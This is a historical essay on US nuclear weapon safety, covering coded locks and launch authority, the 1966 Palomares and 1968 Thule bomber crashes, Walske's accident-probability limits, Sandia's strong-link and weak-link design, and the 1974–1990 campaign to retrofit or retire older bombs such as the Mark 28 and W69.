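An example shows how much depends on who holds the codes. Suppose that after a surprise attack, the President's order reaches a crew six times in ten. In half of the other four cases, a surviving general with delegated authority gets an order through. Without a lock, the crew can fire eight times in ten:

0.6 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8.

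If the lock jams once in a thousand times but the general has the codes, the chance falls only from 0.8 to 0.7992. If only Washington can send the codes, it falls to 0.5994. Nearly all of that 20-point loss comes from keeping the codes in Washington, and jamming accounts for less than a tenth of a point. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how a reliable lock could still badly weaken a deterrent.

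The time needed to enter a code matters less. Blair wrote in 2014, decades after SAC had begun requiring an outside code, that hundreds of land-based missiles could still be fired within two minutes. The revised procedure evidently still allowed a very fast launch, whatever SAC had expected in the 1960s.

A lock can also make an authorised order easier to carry out, by allowing commanders to keep weapons in places or conditions that would otherwise be too dangerous. Bellovin writes that the Pentagon liked PALs partly because short-range weapons could stay with forward units in West Germany, where a Soviet advance might overrun them. Without locks, a cautious government might have kept the weapons further back, where troops would have taken longer to reach them. Rivet Save similarly let SAC keep its missiles on alert with fewer crews, because an outside code made it safer for one officer to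 sleep.

This protection weakens once fighting starts. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the risk of unauthorised launch is greater after a first limited strike, just when leaders most need to control escalation. If one code unlocked many weapons, for example, a President who released it for a single strike would also unlock the rest. Separate codes would avoid that, but commanders would need another message for each new strike, possibly over damaged communications.

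Blair reports that a classified Pentagon investigation in the 1990s found that hackers could have taken over a radio transmitter used to send launch orders to Trident submarines. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately obey a launch order that arrived without warning. The Air Force did not adopt the change for Minuteman crews, because they could lose their missiles if they delayed during a surprise attack.

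## Palomares, Thule and the design of strong links and weak links

Coded locks guarded against unauthorized use but did not make a bomb safer in a crash or a fire. Two bomber crashes overseas, in 1966 and 1968, turned the government's attention back to accidents. Less than two months after the second crash, the Defense Department set numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. Sandia's engineers then found they could not show that their existing hardware met the limits, so they developed a new design for a weapon's electrical system.

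### The two crashes

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 on airborne alert collided with its refuelling tanker above the Spanish village of Palomares. Four of the eleven airmen survived. The high explosive in two of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs went off when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium over soil and crops. Searchers recovered a third bomb on land and raised the fourth from the sea on 7 April. The National Security Archive says that the explosive in three bombs went off, but the official count of two fits better with the recovery of the other two.

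Crews shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation from Palomares to the United States. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang 2012), a Sandia engineer's introduction to the subject, states that any plutonium from earlier accidents had stayed on the property of the military base involved. At Palomares, plutonium fell on Spanish farmland, so the two governments had to negotiate how much could stay in the ground.

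The second crash took place on 21 January 1968 near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. SAC kept a B-52 over the base around the clock so that, if the base's missile warning station went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. The bomber crashed on the sea ice several miles from the runway while trying to land, and six of its seven crew survived. The impact and the fuel fire destroyed all four bombs, and their high explosive detonated. Over four months, clean-up crews removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris. The official summaries that Wolfgang reproduces give the quantities removed from each site but not the area affected. According to the Thule summary, the amount of contamination was unknown, although samples taken after the clean-up gave normal readings.

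None of the eight bombs produced a nuclear yield.

### The end of airborne alert

The government cut back airborne alert after Palomares and ended it after Thule, the next day according to Weaver. Donnell lists this as a Defense Department decision to reduce the weapons' exposure to accidents. Stevens gives a different official reason for the earlier cutback, that the flights were increasingly expensive and that missiles on land and in submarines had taken over the targets SAC needed to hit quickly. He introduces this reason with "supposedly", so he may not have believed it. Either way, the flights mattered less to readiness in 1968 than in 1961, which made them easier to give up.

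Ending the flights probably did more for safety in the next few years than any new device. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell, found that no accident since 1968 had scattered plutonium from an American weapon. Weapons with the new electrical system did not enter service until 1977, so the system cannot explain why there were no such accidents in the first nine years.

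Some of the pressure for better hardware came from the Air Force itself. In April 1966 a committee of its scientific advisers under Edward Teller, of the Livermore laboratory, recommended an urgent study of mechanical safing for nuclear bombs and, if it proved feasible, its use in all existing and future bombs. Livermore, whose mechanical device had already failed in the Polaris warhead, proposed a feature that would also guard against unauthorised use. In March 1967 Jack Howard, a Sandia executive who had led the Defense Department's part in the Palomares recovery, wrote to Teller to warn against combining the two functions. Sandia pursued an electrical solution instead.

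### Walske's limits

Carl Walske chaired the Military Liaison Committee, through which the Defense Department dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1967 he began to review the safety requirements for new weapons. A typical one, for an antimissile warhead, limited the probability of a premature nuclear detonation from random component failure to one in a million during storage, transport and handling. It did not specify whether this limit applied per weapon, per year or to the whole stockpile.

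Stevens reports the calculation that worried Walske. If the limit applied to each weapon and the country had about 10,000 weapons, the risk for the stockpile was

10⁻⁶ × 10⁴ = 10⁻²,

or about one chance in 100 that a weapon would go off by accident. No official could have defended that in public. Sandia's designers explained that they had meant one in a million for each weapon that went through an accident, which is a much smaller risk because few weapons ever do.

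Walske's letter of 14 March 1968 separated the two situations. It set these limits on the probability of a premature nuclear detonation:

- one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per warhead over its lifetime, in normal storage and operation;
- one in a million (10⁻⁶) per warhead for each accident or exposure to abnormal conditions;
- one in 10,000 after launch, until the warhead receives its final arming signal.

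The letter defined normal conditions as those in which the weapon must keep its full reliability. Nobody expects a weapon to work after abnormal conditions, such as a crash or a fire, so designers can let it fail as long as it fails safely. The same calculation for normal conditions now gave 10⁻⁹ × 10⁴ = 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000 for the stockpile.

The National Security Archive, summarising Brodie's 1987 Sandia history, describes the standard differently, as an annual risk of no more than one in a million for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more. The letter gives no annual figure or arsenal size, so this version is probably a national total derived from it. The two agree if a weapon's lifetime is ten years, because a stockpile risk of one in 100,000 over that period is one in a million a year. The letter's limit for accidents gives the same annual figure if one weapon a year is in an accident.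 Serious accidents happened at roughly that rate from 1950 to 1980, but Palomares and Thule each exposed four bombs at once. The letter's wording is therefore the more reliable guide to what designers had to achieve.

Walske wrote that he understood from informal talks with the laboratories that the limits would not lengthen weapon development or make weapons more expensive, but this turned out to be too optimistic.

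### What fire did to the circuits

Before Walske's letter, Tom Brumleve, a Sandia engineer at Livermore, had written a report called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", in which he pointed out that Sandia had far more people assessing whether weapons would work than whether they were safe. Managers recalled the report, partly because they feared for the laboratory's standing in Washington. But Howard circulated it to selected reviewers, and in late February 1968 he called what Stevens believed was Sandia's first management review of nuclear safety. That summer Sandia created a safety department under Stevens. As Stevens saw it, the department had about two years to produce a new approach that improved safety by orders of magnitude, or management would disband it and return its staff to development work.

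The department first tried to calculate the risk. To keep the work unclassified for an outside contractor, the engineers drew the circuit of an imaginary electric stove, with switching functions much like those of an early weapon. They then used Sandia's fastest scientific computer to look for every combination of faults that could turn the stove on by mistake, but there were far too many to examine.

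They also tested real materials in a fire, and the results contradicted the assumptions behind existing weapons. According to Donnell, designers had assumed that soldered joints would come open and that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud. But melted solder can open one connection, then harden and close another, and some short circuits set off further faults.

Engineers coat circuit boards in plastic to protect them and keep the conductors apart. The bigger surprise was that this insulation could conduct electricity after a fire. When the plastic is heated without oxygen, as inside a sealed weapon, it chars, and its electrical resistance falls sharply and permanently. By early 1972 the tests covered a range of boards and coatings, and every combination was liable to short between circuits within a certain range of temperatures and heating times. After a fire, a weapon's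 wiring diagram therefore no longer reliably showed which circuits were connected.

One of the damaged boards came from the W72, a new warhead for the Walleye guided bomb. In that test, a very large current through a ground circuit had charred the coating and splattered metal between the conductors. Sandia's managers asked the Commission to stop production and recall the five or so units the Defense Department already had. Engineers then added fuses to limit the current. Sandia had designed the faulty circuit and the services had not yet deployed any units, so the correction met none of the objections it might have met later.

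### Barriers that fail in a planned order

Stan Spray, who led the group responsible for new safety concepts, and his colleagues stopped trying to predict everything a burning weapon might do. They looked for a few parts whose behaviour they could predict, and arranged them so that safety did not depend on the rest of the circuit. They had the basic scheme, which became known as Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS), by mid-1969 and briefed the Defense Department on it in late 1970.

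The exclusion region is a space inside the weapon that holds the parts essential to a nuclear detonation, such as the firing set and the detonators. A metal barrier around it keeps out external electricity, including current from damaged wiring, batteries and lightning. The arming and firing power still has to get in when the President orders the weapon's use, so the barrier needs an entrance.

A strong link blocks that entrance. It is a rugged switch that stays open, isolating the detonators, until it receives a particular pattern of pulses called the unique signal. The old ready/safe switch closed on 28 volts of direct current, which a damaged aircraft could easily supply. Before the department existed, Peurifoy had suggested replacing that current with a special signal. The weapon does not store the pattern, so a fault inside it cannot supply the whole signal. According to Weaver, a strong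 link that receives the wrong pattern locks permanently in the safe position.

Designers generally use two strong links. One responds to a signal that a person intends to use the weapon, and the other to a signal that the weapon is on a real delivery path. The intent signal corrects the weakness exposed at Goldsboro, because a crash that imitates a release is very unlikely to reproduce the pattern a crew member has to send.

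Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks* describes a modern version in the W76-1 warhead for the Navy's Trident missile. Its two strong links are an electrical shutter and a magnetic shutter. Power from the thermal battery can reach the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators only when both are open. Sandia uses mechanical parts because their behaviour in an accident is easier to predict.

Because no switch can survive every fire, the design also needs a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails permanently in an accident before the strong links do. A capacitor in the firing set can serve as a weak link if heat destroys its insulating material at a low temperature. Wolfgang compares strong and weak links to a steel combination lock and an ice cream bar left in the same fire, where the ice cream melts before the lock softens.

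The table shows how, in Wolfgang's simplified account, the parts add up to Walske's limits.

| Situation | What keeps the weapon safe | Combined chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling | An ordinary safety switch and two strong links, each credited with one in 1,000 | One in a billion |
| Accident with stray electricity | Two strong links, with the ordinary switch assumed to have failed | One in a million |
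| Accident with stray electricity and fire | Two strong links until the weak link fails, then the weak link | One in a million |

### One bomb in a fuel fire

If a bomber carrying a bomb of this design crashes on take-off and burns, the weak link is meant to fail before the strong link. Donnell gives example failure temperatures of 300°F for a weak-link capacitor and 1,100°F for a strong link.

In the first moments, torn wiring puts 28 volts on the bomb's arming cable. An old ready/safe switch could close, but the strong link stays open because a steady current is not the unique signal it requires. Heat from the fire then chars circuit boards outside the exclusion region, and they start to conduct, creating several unplanned paths for power. In the worst case, the heat also sets off the thermal battery, which gives the bomb its own source of power. The metal barrier and the strong links still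 keep that power away from the detonators.

How long they have to do so depends on the fire. For illustration, take flames at 1,800°F and a bomb that starts at 70°F. If both links warm at the same rate, and the gap between their temperature and that of the flames shrinks by about 63 per cent every 30 minutes, their temperature after *t* minutes is

T = 1,800 − 1,730 × e^(−t/30).

The capacitor reaches 300°F after about 4 minutes, and the strong links reach 1,100°F after about 27. During the first 4 minutes the bomb could still fire if power reached the firing set, but the strong links are far below the temperature at which they fail. After that the capacitor cannot hold the charge needed to fire the bomb, even if current gets through when the strong links fail about 23 minutes later.

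A real fire heats one side of a weapon more than the other. With these figures, the strong link would fail first only if it heated more than about six times as fast as the weak link. Engineers can make this less likely by mounting the two parts close together. A crash that crushes the bomb without heating it leaves the thermal weak link intact, so the strong links have to hold alone. Weaver notes that designers are encouraged to add other weak links that fail under impact or crushing.

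Nothing in this sequence stops the high explosive from burning or detonating. If it detonates at a single point, the weapon depends on one-point safety to prevent a significant nuclear yield, but plutonium still scatters, as it did at Palomares.

### The odds of a false signal

Suppose the unique signal has 24 pulses, each long or short, and that stray electricity in an accident produces 24 pulses at random, with both lengths equally likely and each pulse independent of the others. There are 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible patterns, so the chance that the stray pulses match the signal is about one in 17 million.

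This result depends heavily on the strong link locking after one wrong pattern. If it did not lock, and damaged wiring sent it ten random patterns a second for an hour, it would receive 36,000 patterns, and the chance that one of them matched would be about one in 470.

The assumption of equal odds is less important. If the signal has 12 long and 12 short pulses, any bias towards one length makes a match less likely. Independence matters more, because real electrical noise often repeats. A source that switches regularly back and forth would match a signal of alternating long and short pulses, however many pulses it had. Designers therefore need an irregular pattern that does not resemble any common power supply. Wolfgang gives the example of the 440-volt supply used in industry.

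Engineers assume a strong link has a failure rate of one in 1,000, although the chance of accidentally matching a 24-pulse signal would be thousands of times smaller. The higher figure allows for other kinds of failure, such as a crash that bends the mechanism or a manufacturing fault.

These features also create ways for the weapon to fail when it is needed. The electrical strong link in the W76-1 has 250 pieces, with 180 different parts among them. Marcus Craig, the Sandia manager responsible for it, told Sandia Lab News that the more that goes into a system, the more can go wrong. A faulty signal from the crew's equipment could also lock the weapon permanently in the safe position. But the crew sends the signal as part of arming, so the design need not delay takeoff.

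According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Nuclear Weapons* (2015), the first weapon with the full design was the B61-5 bomb, in 1977. Some accounts give 1976, which may refer to an earlier stage of production. Sandia used the design in every later weapon, but refitting the older ones took much longer and caused serious disputes.

### Insensitive high explosive

Walske's limits covered nuclear explosions, but the damage at Palomares and Thule came from conventional explosives and the plutonium they scattered. Stevens asked a small group to work out what risk of scattered plutonium the public might accept. The group concluded that the limit would have to be too strict for designers to work with.

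Sandia and Los Alamos first considered protecting the explosive with a strong case. From 1968 to 1970 they studied a "super-safe" bomb for SAC's alert aircraft whose explosive would not detonate in a crash or fire. The case would have made the bomb several inches wider and proportionally heavier, and Stevens thought the Air Force would probably not want it. The project produced an early ready/safe switch operated by a train of pulses, and cockpit equipment to send them.

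In April 1972 a joint group from the two laboratories recommended using insensitive high explosive in a proposed high-yield bomb. This explosive needs a much stronger shock to detonate than conventional explosive does, so it is far less likely to go off in a crash or fire, but the bomb's detonators can still set it off. The leading candidate was a compound called TATB, mixed with a plastic binder.

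Strong and weak links keep power from the detonators, but they cannot stop heat or impact from setting off the explosive directly. The new explosive makes that less likely, though a fire can still burn it and melt the core. For aircraft weapons, the House Armed Services Committee panel therefore recommended using it with a fire-resistant pit, a core enclosed so that molten plutonium does not escape. The panel called these the two most important features then available for preventing plutonium from spreading after an aircraft fire or crash.

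Insensitive explosive releases less energy for its weight than conventional explosive, so a warhead needs more of it. The added weight can reduce the number of warheads a missile carries or shorten its range. In 1983 designers chose conventional explosive for the W88, a new warhead for the Trident II, and placed the warheads close to a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate. The Drell panel questioned both decisions. It attributed such choices more broadly to the priority that Cold War programmes gave to yield, payload and range. Insensitive explosive would not have slowed a launch, so the objection concerned performance more than readiness.

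### Shared failures and untestable numbers

Two strong links give one in a million only if they fail independently. Suppose each fails once in 1,000 accidents, and that one in 100 of those failures has a cause that disables both, such as the same bad batch of metal or the same blow. The chance that both fail is then about

(0.01 × 0.001) + (0.00099 × 0.00099) ≈ 0.000011,

or one in 90,000, which is eleven times worse than Walske's limit. Even if only one failure in 1,000 has a shared cause, the pair misses the limit by a factor of two. Weaver warns that real independence becomes harder to achieve as a weapon becomes more complicated. Using one electrical and one magnetic link should help, since the two are less likely to share a weakness.

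Testing cannot establish that the devices are reliable enough. The tests destroy the hardware, and Wolfgang points out that proving a single device has no more than a one-in-a-million chance of failure would use up far more parts than the factories would ever make for the weapons. Designers therefore combine parts that are each credited with a one-in-1,000 chance of failure, but supporting even that figure with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, under a single set of conditions. Donnell adds that no number of tests would be enough, because nobody knows the full range of accidents in advance.

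For these reasons, the people who developed the new design did not rely on the numbers that had prompted it. Stevens distrusted the contractors' estimates, some smaller than one in ten billion, because no accident data could support them. He and his counterpart at Livermore agreed not to attach probabilities to safety analyses. He preferred that engineers lay the safety parts on a table, state how each would behave in a fire or crash, and invite sceptics to prove them wrong. Weaver writes more confidently that a properly built system meets Walske's limits whatever the accident. This reasonably summarizes the design's purpose, but the one-in-a-million figure comes from multiplying estimates for separate parts, and nobody has measured it.

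The Army's safety committee studied the Safeguard antimissile system four times during its development and made about a hundred recommendations, most of which the Army had not carried out by 1972. In May of that year, after Sandia's adviser briefed it on burned circuits, the committee agreed unanimously that the Army's arming equipment did not meet the Defense Department's safety standard for accidents. The project office saw the finding as a threat to its schedule and appealed to Walske in July.

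At the Pentagon, the Army's officer presented a numerical limit for the whole weapon that differed from Walske's, with part of the risk assigned to the Army's own equipment. Walske objected that he had meant his limit to cover the complete system. He then asked whether the evidence supported even the Army's figure. Stevens was the first to answer, saying that the estimate might be valid in normal conditions but that nobody could predict how the hardware would behave in an accident. He offered to give the Army Sandia's test results. The chairman of the Army's safety committee replied that the offer was irrelevant, because his committee did not use numerical standards.

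## Sandia's campaign to refit or retire older weapons, 1974 to 1990

Sandia could build its new safety parts into any weapon still in development, but in 1973 the services held thousands of older bombs and warheads without them. Many were loaded on fueled aircraft standing alert. Between 1974 and 1990, a small group of Sandia engineers pressed the government to retrofit or retire the older weapons.

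Robert Peurifoy led the campaign. He became director of weapon development in September 1973, and he later said that reading the accident reports "scared the hell out of me". By the end of the year he had reviewed the stockpile in light of the fire tests on circuit boards. He concluded that weapons carried by aircraft posed a high risk and needed attention first. He proposed fitting strong links, weak links and a unique signal to the Mark 28, the B43, the B57 and an early model of the B61, all bombs in operational use. Glenn Fowler, the vice-president he reported to, agreed.

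### Opposition inside Sandia

Fowler arranged a briefing for Small Staff, Sandia's top management council, on 1 February 1974. According to Stevens, who then ran the laboratory's safety department, reactions ranged from indifference to direct opposition. Tom Cook, the vice-president in charge of Sandia's Livermore branch, and Al Narath, the vice-president for research, led the opponents. They argued that recommending a retrofit would imply that Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect, and that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones anyway. They also thought a retrofit would use up resources Sandia needed for more challenging research. Their view prevailed. Jack Howard, whose record suggested he would support the idea, apparently stayed out of the argument.

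The managers were defending Sandia's reputation and research budget, and none of their reported arguments concerned the readiness of the bomber force. They also had to consider the Defense Department and the services, which Stevens describes in his foreword as Sandia's one ultimate customer, because a retrofit meant telling them that their weapons had a flaw. Engineers in Peurifoy's position felt a different pressure, because they usually spent their whole careers at Sandia and managers called them back whenever a fault turned up in a weapon they had designed years before.

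### The Fowler letter

In April 1974 Fowler and Peurifoy took the proposal to Major General Ernest Graves, who directed the weapons programme at the Atomic Energy Commission. By then they had added insensitive high explosive to the plan. Graves and his staff listened without committing themselves, so the two men decided to put their concerns on record. Charlie Burks, a Sandia department manager, drafted a letter, and Fowler sent it to Graves on 15 November 1974. It made three main recommendations:

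- the government should retrofit or retire seven types of air-delivered weapon between 1975 and 1985;
- it should replace four other types with new weapons that had the modern safety design;
- until then, it should tell the Secretary of Defense about the risks and limit quick reaction alert with these weapons to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

The last recommendation directly affected readiness. The services regarded alert as the basis of deterrence, and a laboratory that designed weapons for them was now asking them to justify each alert mission.

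Peurifoy later wrote that "fireworks erupted in Washington" because the letter had destroyed officials' "plausible deniability". Don Cotter, the former Sandia engineer who had carried the demonstration lock to Washington in the 1960s, reacted most strongly. By then he advised the Secretary of Defense on atomic energy and chaired the Military Liaison Committee. Schlosser quotes him as saying, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe." Some people in the Pentagon called it "the Halloween letter" because it had shocked him.

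Stevens ranks the Fowler letter with the Klee board's 1957 review as an influence on weapon safety, but he describes the immediate response to the letter as "mostly delaying actions in the guise of requiring detailed safety studies". He was one of the campaigners and worked as a consultant to Peurifoy after retiring in 1985, and he acknowledges that others might interpret parts of the story differently. His dates and documents are therefore more reliable than his view of the other side's motives.

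### The burned-board briefings

Cotter and Graves both visited Sandia, where the staff had set up an exhibit in a secluded hall. It displayed weapon parts that had been burned or crushed, some in Sandia's tests and some in real accidents. Stan Spray, whose group had run the tests, explained how a charred circuit board could carry current to places the designers had never intended. Sandia's staff called the presentation the burned-board briefing. According to Stevens, the two visitors grew so angry that their comments "defied reason".

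Colonel Richard Brodie, the committee's executive secretary under Cotter, soon had insensitive high explosive required for the B77 strategic bomb, the only new weapon then in development. Brodie later retired from the Air Force, joined Sandia and wrote its plan for the older weapons.

Stevens estimated that by the middle of 1985 Sandia had given about 245 briefings to some 2,200 people. About 800 of them came from outside the laboratory, including civilian heads of the services, generals and members of scientific advisory boards. The rest were Sandia employees. By 1990 the audience had grown to about 5,000. These figures measure only Sandia's effort. Officials in Washington changed jobs often, so the engineers had to keep explaining the problem to people who had not made the earlier decisions.

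The briefings had a clearer effect within Sandia. Spray taught courses to hundreds of staff a year and showed designers how their parts behaved in fires. His group reported to senior management rather than to the managers of individual weapon projects. He later said that designers listened more carefully because his group was independent, and that he neither had nor wanted authority over them.

### From studies to a plan

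The main official response to the Fowler letter was a joint safety study of the whole stockpile, which the Military Liaison Committee approved in May 1975. The Energy Research and Development Administration, which had taken over the Commission's weapons work that year, carried out the study with the Defense Department. Stevens calls it a delaying action but praises its quality. The services and laboratories chose the study's members for their technical knowledge, and Spray and his colleague Jay Grear persuaded them to use one method.

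The method let officials decide which weapons to fix first without calculating the absolute chance of an explosion. Reviewers rated each weapon's likely response to an accident against a single definition of modern safety standards. They then ranked the accidents by severity and likelihood, from an aircraft crash with a fire to a lightning strike. A weapon that would respond badly to a severe and fairly likely accident went to the top of the list.

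Officials could also use the lack of numerical risk estimates as a reason to wait. According to the National Security Archive's summary of Brodie's 1987 history, the study found that nobody could predict at what point some accidents would cause a nuclear detonation in any of the weapons, or even show by analysis "how 'unsafe' a weapon was". Strictly applied, this finding might have meant replacing the entire stockpile. But senior officials reasoned that because no accidental detonation had ever occurred, they could commission more studies and let better weapons gradually improve the situation. Sandia's experts found this "laissez-faire" approach disturbing. The officials had a point that they couldn't replace everything at once, but the accident record was too short to justify their confidence.

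In the autumn of 1977 Brodie, now on Peurifoy's staff at Sandia, used the study's findings to draw up a schedule of which weapons the government should retire, retrofit or replace, and when the factories would have room for the work. All of it fitted within the production capacity that the Department of Energy, the latest successor to the Commission, already planned to have. This answered the complaint that retrofits would crowd out new weapons.

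Sandia identified four weapons as "time urgent": the Mark 28 and B53 bombs, the Genie air-to-air rocket and the Army's Nike Hercules air-defence missile.

The Department of Energy sent the plan to the Pentagon in September 1978. By 20 March 1979 the Pentagon had endorsed in principle the goal of improving safety and control, but said it preferred to replace weapons. It would consider retrofits only if they did not interfere with production of new weapons. It accepted two of the proposed retrofits, asked for more study of ten other weapon systems and recommended leaving out 17.

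In April 1980, after the programme had been accepted, Sandia's president, Morgan Sparks, told the House Armed Services Committee that the budget did not include the funding requested for it. Stevens writes that the government eventually carried out only three hardware retrofits, although early retirements and changes in deployment met some of the plan's other objectives. Brodie, whose history covers the period to 1986, reports that the stockpile was in an "improved safety position" but that the same four weapons were still a concern.

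### The fire at Grand Forks

On 15 September 1980, a B-52 on alert at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota caught fire with twelve nuclear weapons aboard, a mix of Mark 28 bombs and Short-Range Attack Missiles (SRAMs) with W69 warheads. The wind blew the flames away from the weapons. Three days later a Titan II missile exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, and threw its warhead clear.

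Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore laboratory, told a closed Senate hearing in 1988 that if the wind had been different, the Grand Forks fire "could probably have been worse than Chernobyl". Burning plutonium from twelve weapons would have released far less radioactivity than the Chernobyl reactor did, although people downwind could have inhaled dangerous amounts of it. A nuclear explosion would have been a much greater disaster, but nobody knew how likely that was.

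The fire made the Air Force more willing to listen to the engineers. In June 1980 Peurifoy, Burks and Spray had briefed Major General Howard Leaf, the service's inspector general. In December Peurifoy briefed a retired general, Ed Giller, who raised the matter with the chief of staff, General Lew Allen, who had worked at Los Alamos early in his career. Leaf then asked for a second briefing, which he received in January 1981. Stevens credits Leaf with improving firefighting at SAC bases and the way alert crews started the engines of their B-52s.

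Leaf also asked Harold Smith, an Air Force consultant, to check Sandia's claim that nobody could predict how older weapons would behave in a severe accident. Smith disagreed. He expected short circuits to ground to keep power away from the sensitive parts, so that a burned weapon would become a dud. He considered this a problem of reliability, not safety. Stevens calls this "incredibly naïve" because Sandia's fire tests had already contradicted his assumption about short circuits.

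Smith may still have been right that a typical burned weapon would become a dud, but the dispute was about the exceptions. If one weapon in 1,000 detonated in a fire, the risk would be a thousand times higher than the one-in-a-million limit Walske had set in 1968. Smith's argument that a nuclear explosion was unlikely therefore could not establish that the weapons met the standard.

According to Schlosser, the Air Force review that reached this reassuring conclusion also urged the service to speed up the Mark 28 retrofit and, in the meantime, to take "extraordinary steps" to prevent fires around the bombs. Schlosser writes that the Air Force did neither. Stevens describes better firefighting, however, so the service seems to have done something about fires, though perhaps less than the review wanted.

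### The Mark 28

The Mark 28 topped Sandia's list of weapons to correct. Schlosser describes it as the most widely deployed bomb in SAC in 1974, so retrofitting it would have protected more alert aircraft than retrofitting a rarer weapon. The new safety parts would work only if the bomber could send the unique signal. To prepare for this, Peurifoy had quietly arranged for a signal generator to be put into the cockpit boxes that Sandia built for SAC's coded locks.

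The retrofit began in 1984, ten years after Peurifoy first proposed it. It stopped a year later because the programme had run out of money, and resumed in 1988. The last Mark 28s left service in 1991, which means many of the retrofitted bombs can have served for only a few years afterwards. The pause shows how weak the 1979 agreement was. The Pentagon had accepted the principle, but new weapons had priority for money and factories.

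### The W69 and the SRAM

Sandia had a harder time making its case against the W69 because the weapon was newer. Sandia placed it in an interim period between the warheads designed before Walske's limits and those with the full modern design. Fowler had questioned its safety in his 1974 letter. According to Schlosser, SAC was still loading about a thousand of the missiles that carried it onto alert bombers in 1988.

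In February 1988 Peurifoy, by then a vice-president, wrote to Troy Wade, the acting head of defence programmes at the Department of Energy. He invited the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body that had replaced the Military Liaison Committee, to come to Sandia for a briefing on older weapons. He received no reply. In March Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the problem with Joseph Salgado, the department's under secretary. Salgado agreed that it was serious and that both cabinet secretaries should have heard about it, but he referred Welber back to Wade. Wade then exchanged letters with Robert Barker, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy. Stevens calls their correspondence evasive.

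The breakthrough started with an unrelated dispute among Department of Energy officials about the department's safety procedures. The report on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* gave them a reason to order an outside review. They chose Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer who had worked on weapons policy in the White House, to lead it. As Moe's panel looked for weaknesses in the department's management, it increasingly used the W69 as its main example.

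In July 1988 the panel concluded that attention to safety had "waned" and that the potential for a nuclear weapon accident would "remain unacceptably high" until the government dealt with the issues. It wanted the Department of Energy to take the lead on safety in the Nuclear Weapons Council and to bring serious disputes to both cabinet secretaries.

Moe had more freedom to speak than Sandia's staff, but his panel was not independent of the campaign. Peurifoy was the panel's technical adviser, Stevens was a consultant to it, and Brodie was its executive secretary. Its support for Sandia's position is therefore weaker evidence than a separate technical review would have been. Its account of how the concerns had stalled is more credible, because Sandia had the letters to prove it.

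Sandia's leaders were still cautious. In March 1989 Peurifoy had Sandia's lawyers investigate whether the laboratory had properly warned the government. They found that it had met its obligations and sometimes gone outside normal channels. Shortly before leaving office that spring, Welber signed another letter of concern. His staff had drafted it for the under secretary, but Welber softened it and sent it to Wade instead, to protect Sandia's relations with the office directly above it. That letter also went unanswered.

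Senator John Glenn visited Sandia on 26 April 1989 while he was in New Mexico to support another senator's campaign. Peurifoy gave him a half-hour briefing that included a picture of the Grand Forks fire. Glenn asked whether James Watkins, a retired admiral who had just become Secretary of Energy, knew about the problem. When Peurifoy said he did not, Glenn promised to raise it with Watkins on a trip they were about to take together.

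Watkins's department then hired Moe to brief Watkins and the new Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney. Moe insisted that Peurifoy attend. Peurifoy's immediate boss refused to approve the travel money, and Al Narath, who had opposed the retrofits in 1974 and was now Sandia's president, wanted him at a staff meeting that day. After some discussion, Narath let him attend the briefing. Moe recalled that Watkins's first reaction was that an accident would be terrible and would embarrass the President.

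Even with a cabinet secretary's support, the campaigners first got another study. In autumn 1989 the Nuclear Weapons Council set up a safety committee, which ordered a review of the W69 and the SRAM. Barker wrote the review's terms of reference, which required specific estimates of the probability of an accident. The Department of Energy's representative on the joint safety group had already said in a minority opinion that the system did not meet the standards, but his judgement, like most of Sandia's, was qualitative. Barker's demand for numbers was reasonable for an official who had to weigh risk against military need, though the 1975 study had found that nobody could calculate them reliably.

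The Washington Post reported that Pentagon officials also objected when the Department of Energy tried to mention the SRAM's safety problems in a routine report to President Bush, and that the dispute delayed the report for more than three months. Watkins told the newspaper that he had used the dispute to get the Pentagon to approve the new safety committee.

Congress held hearings on weapon safety in May 1990, and the Post published several articles on it by R. Jeffrey Smith. In June Cheney ordered the SRAMs off alert bombers temporarily, and in December he made the order permanent. Stevens said this removed the last deficient weapon system from operational deployment. He attributed the result to commitment, perseverance, knowledge of how the system worked, luck and "a leak to the media".

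The end of the Cold War probably mattered at least as much. By the time Cheney acted, communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, and a surprise Soviet attack seemed much less likely. Moe said resistance was stronger in the 1970s and early 1980s, when many more weapons needed fixing and withdrawing them would have caused bigger operational problems.

The House Armed Services Committee's panel under Sidney Drell published its report that same December. The panel's three physicists recommended modern electrical safety and insensitive high explosive throughout the stockpile, and were troubled that serious issues had "remained unattended for so many years". They also criticised the Department of Energy for leaving its senior weapons post without a confirmed appointee for most of the Council's first three and a half years. Because they had no part in Sandia's campaign, their report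 supports Peurifoy's case more strongly than the Moe panel's does.

### Were the objections sound?

The recorded reasons for rejecting retrofits mostly concerned money, production and authority rather than readiness, though Moe remembered military officers often saying that their job was to be ready to use the weapons and that they did not want to be bothered with analysis. A retrofit does take weapons out of service while technicians work on them, but a schedule like Brodie's could spread the loss over several years. Removing the SRAMs from alert was a greater loss because it took a missile away from the bombers without giving them a safer one, although the bombers could still stand alert with other weapons.

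Cost was a more serious objection. The Defense Nuclear Agency warned that retrofits would probably reduce the funds available for future weapons. According to Schlosser, the White House budget office estimated that retrofitting the two most common Air Force bombs would cost $360 million, while Peurifoy estimated about $100,000 per weapon. The two figures are consistent if the programme covered about 3,600 bombs. For comparison, the Air Force planned in 1979 to spend at least $10 billion equipping B-52s with cruise missiles.

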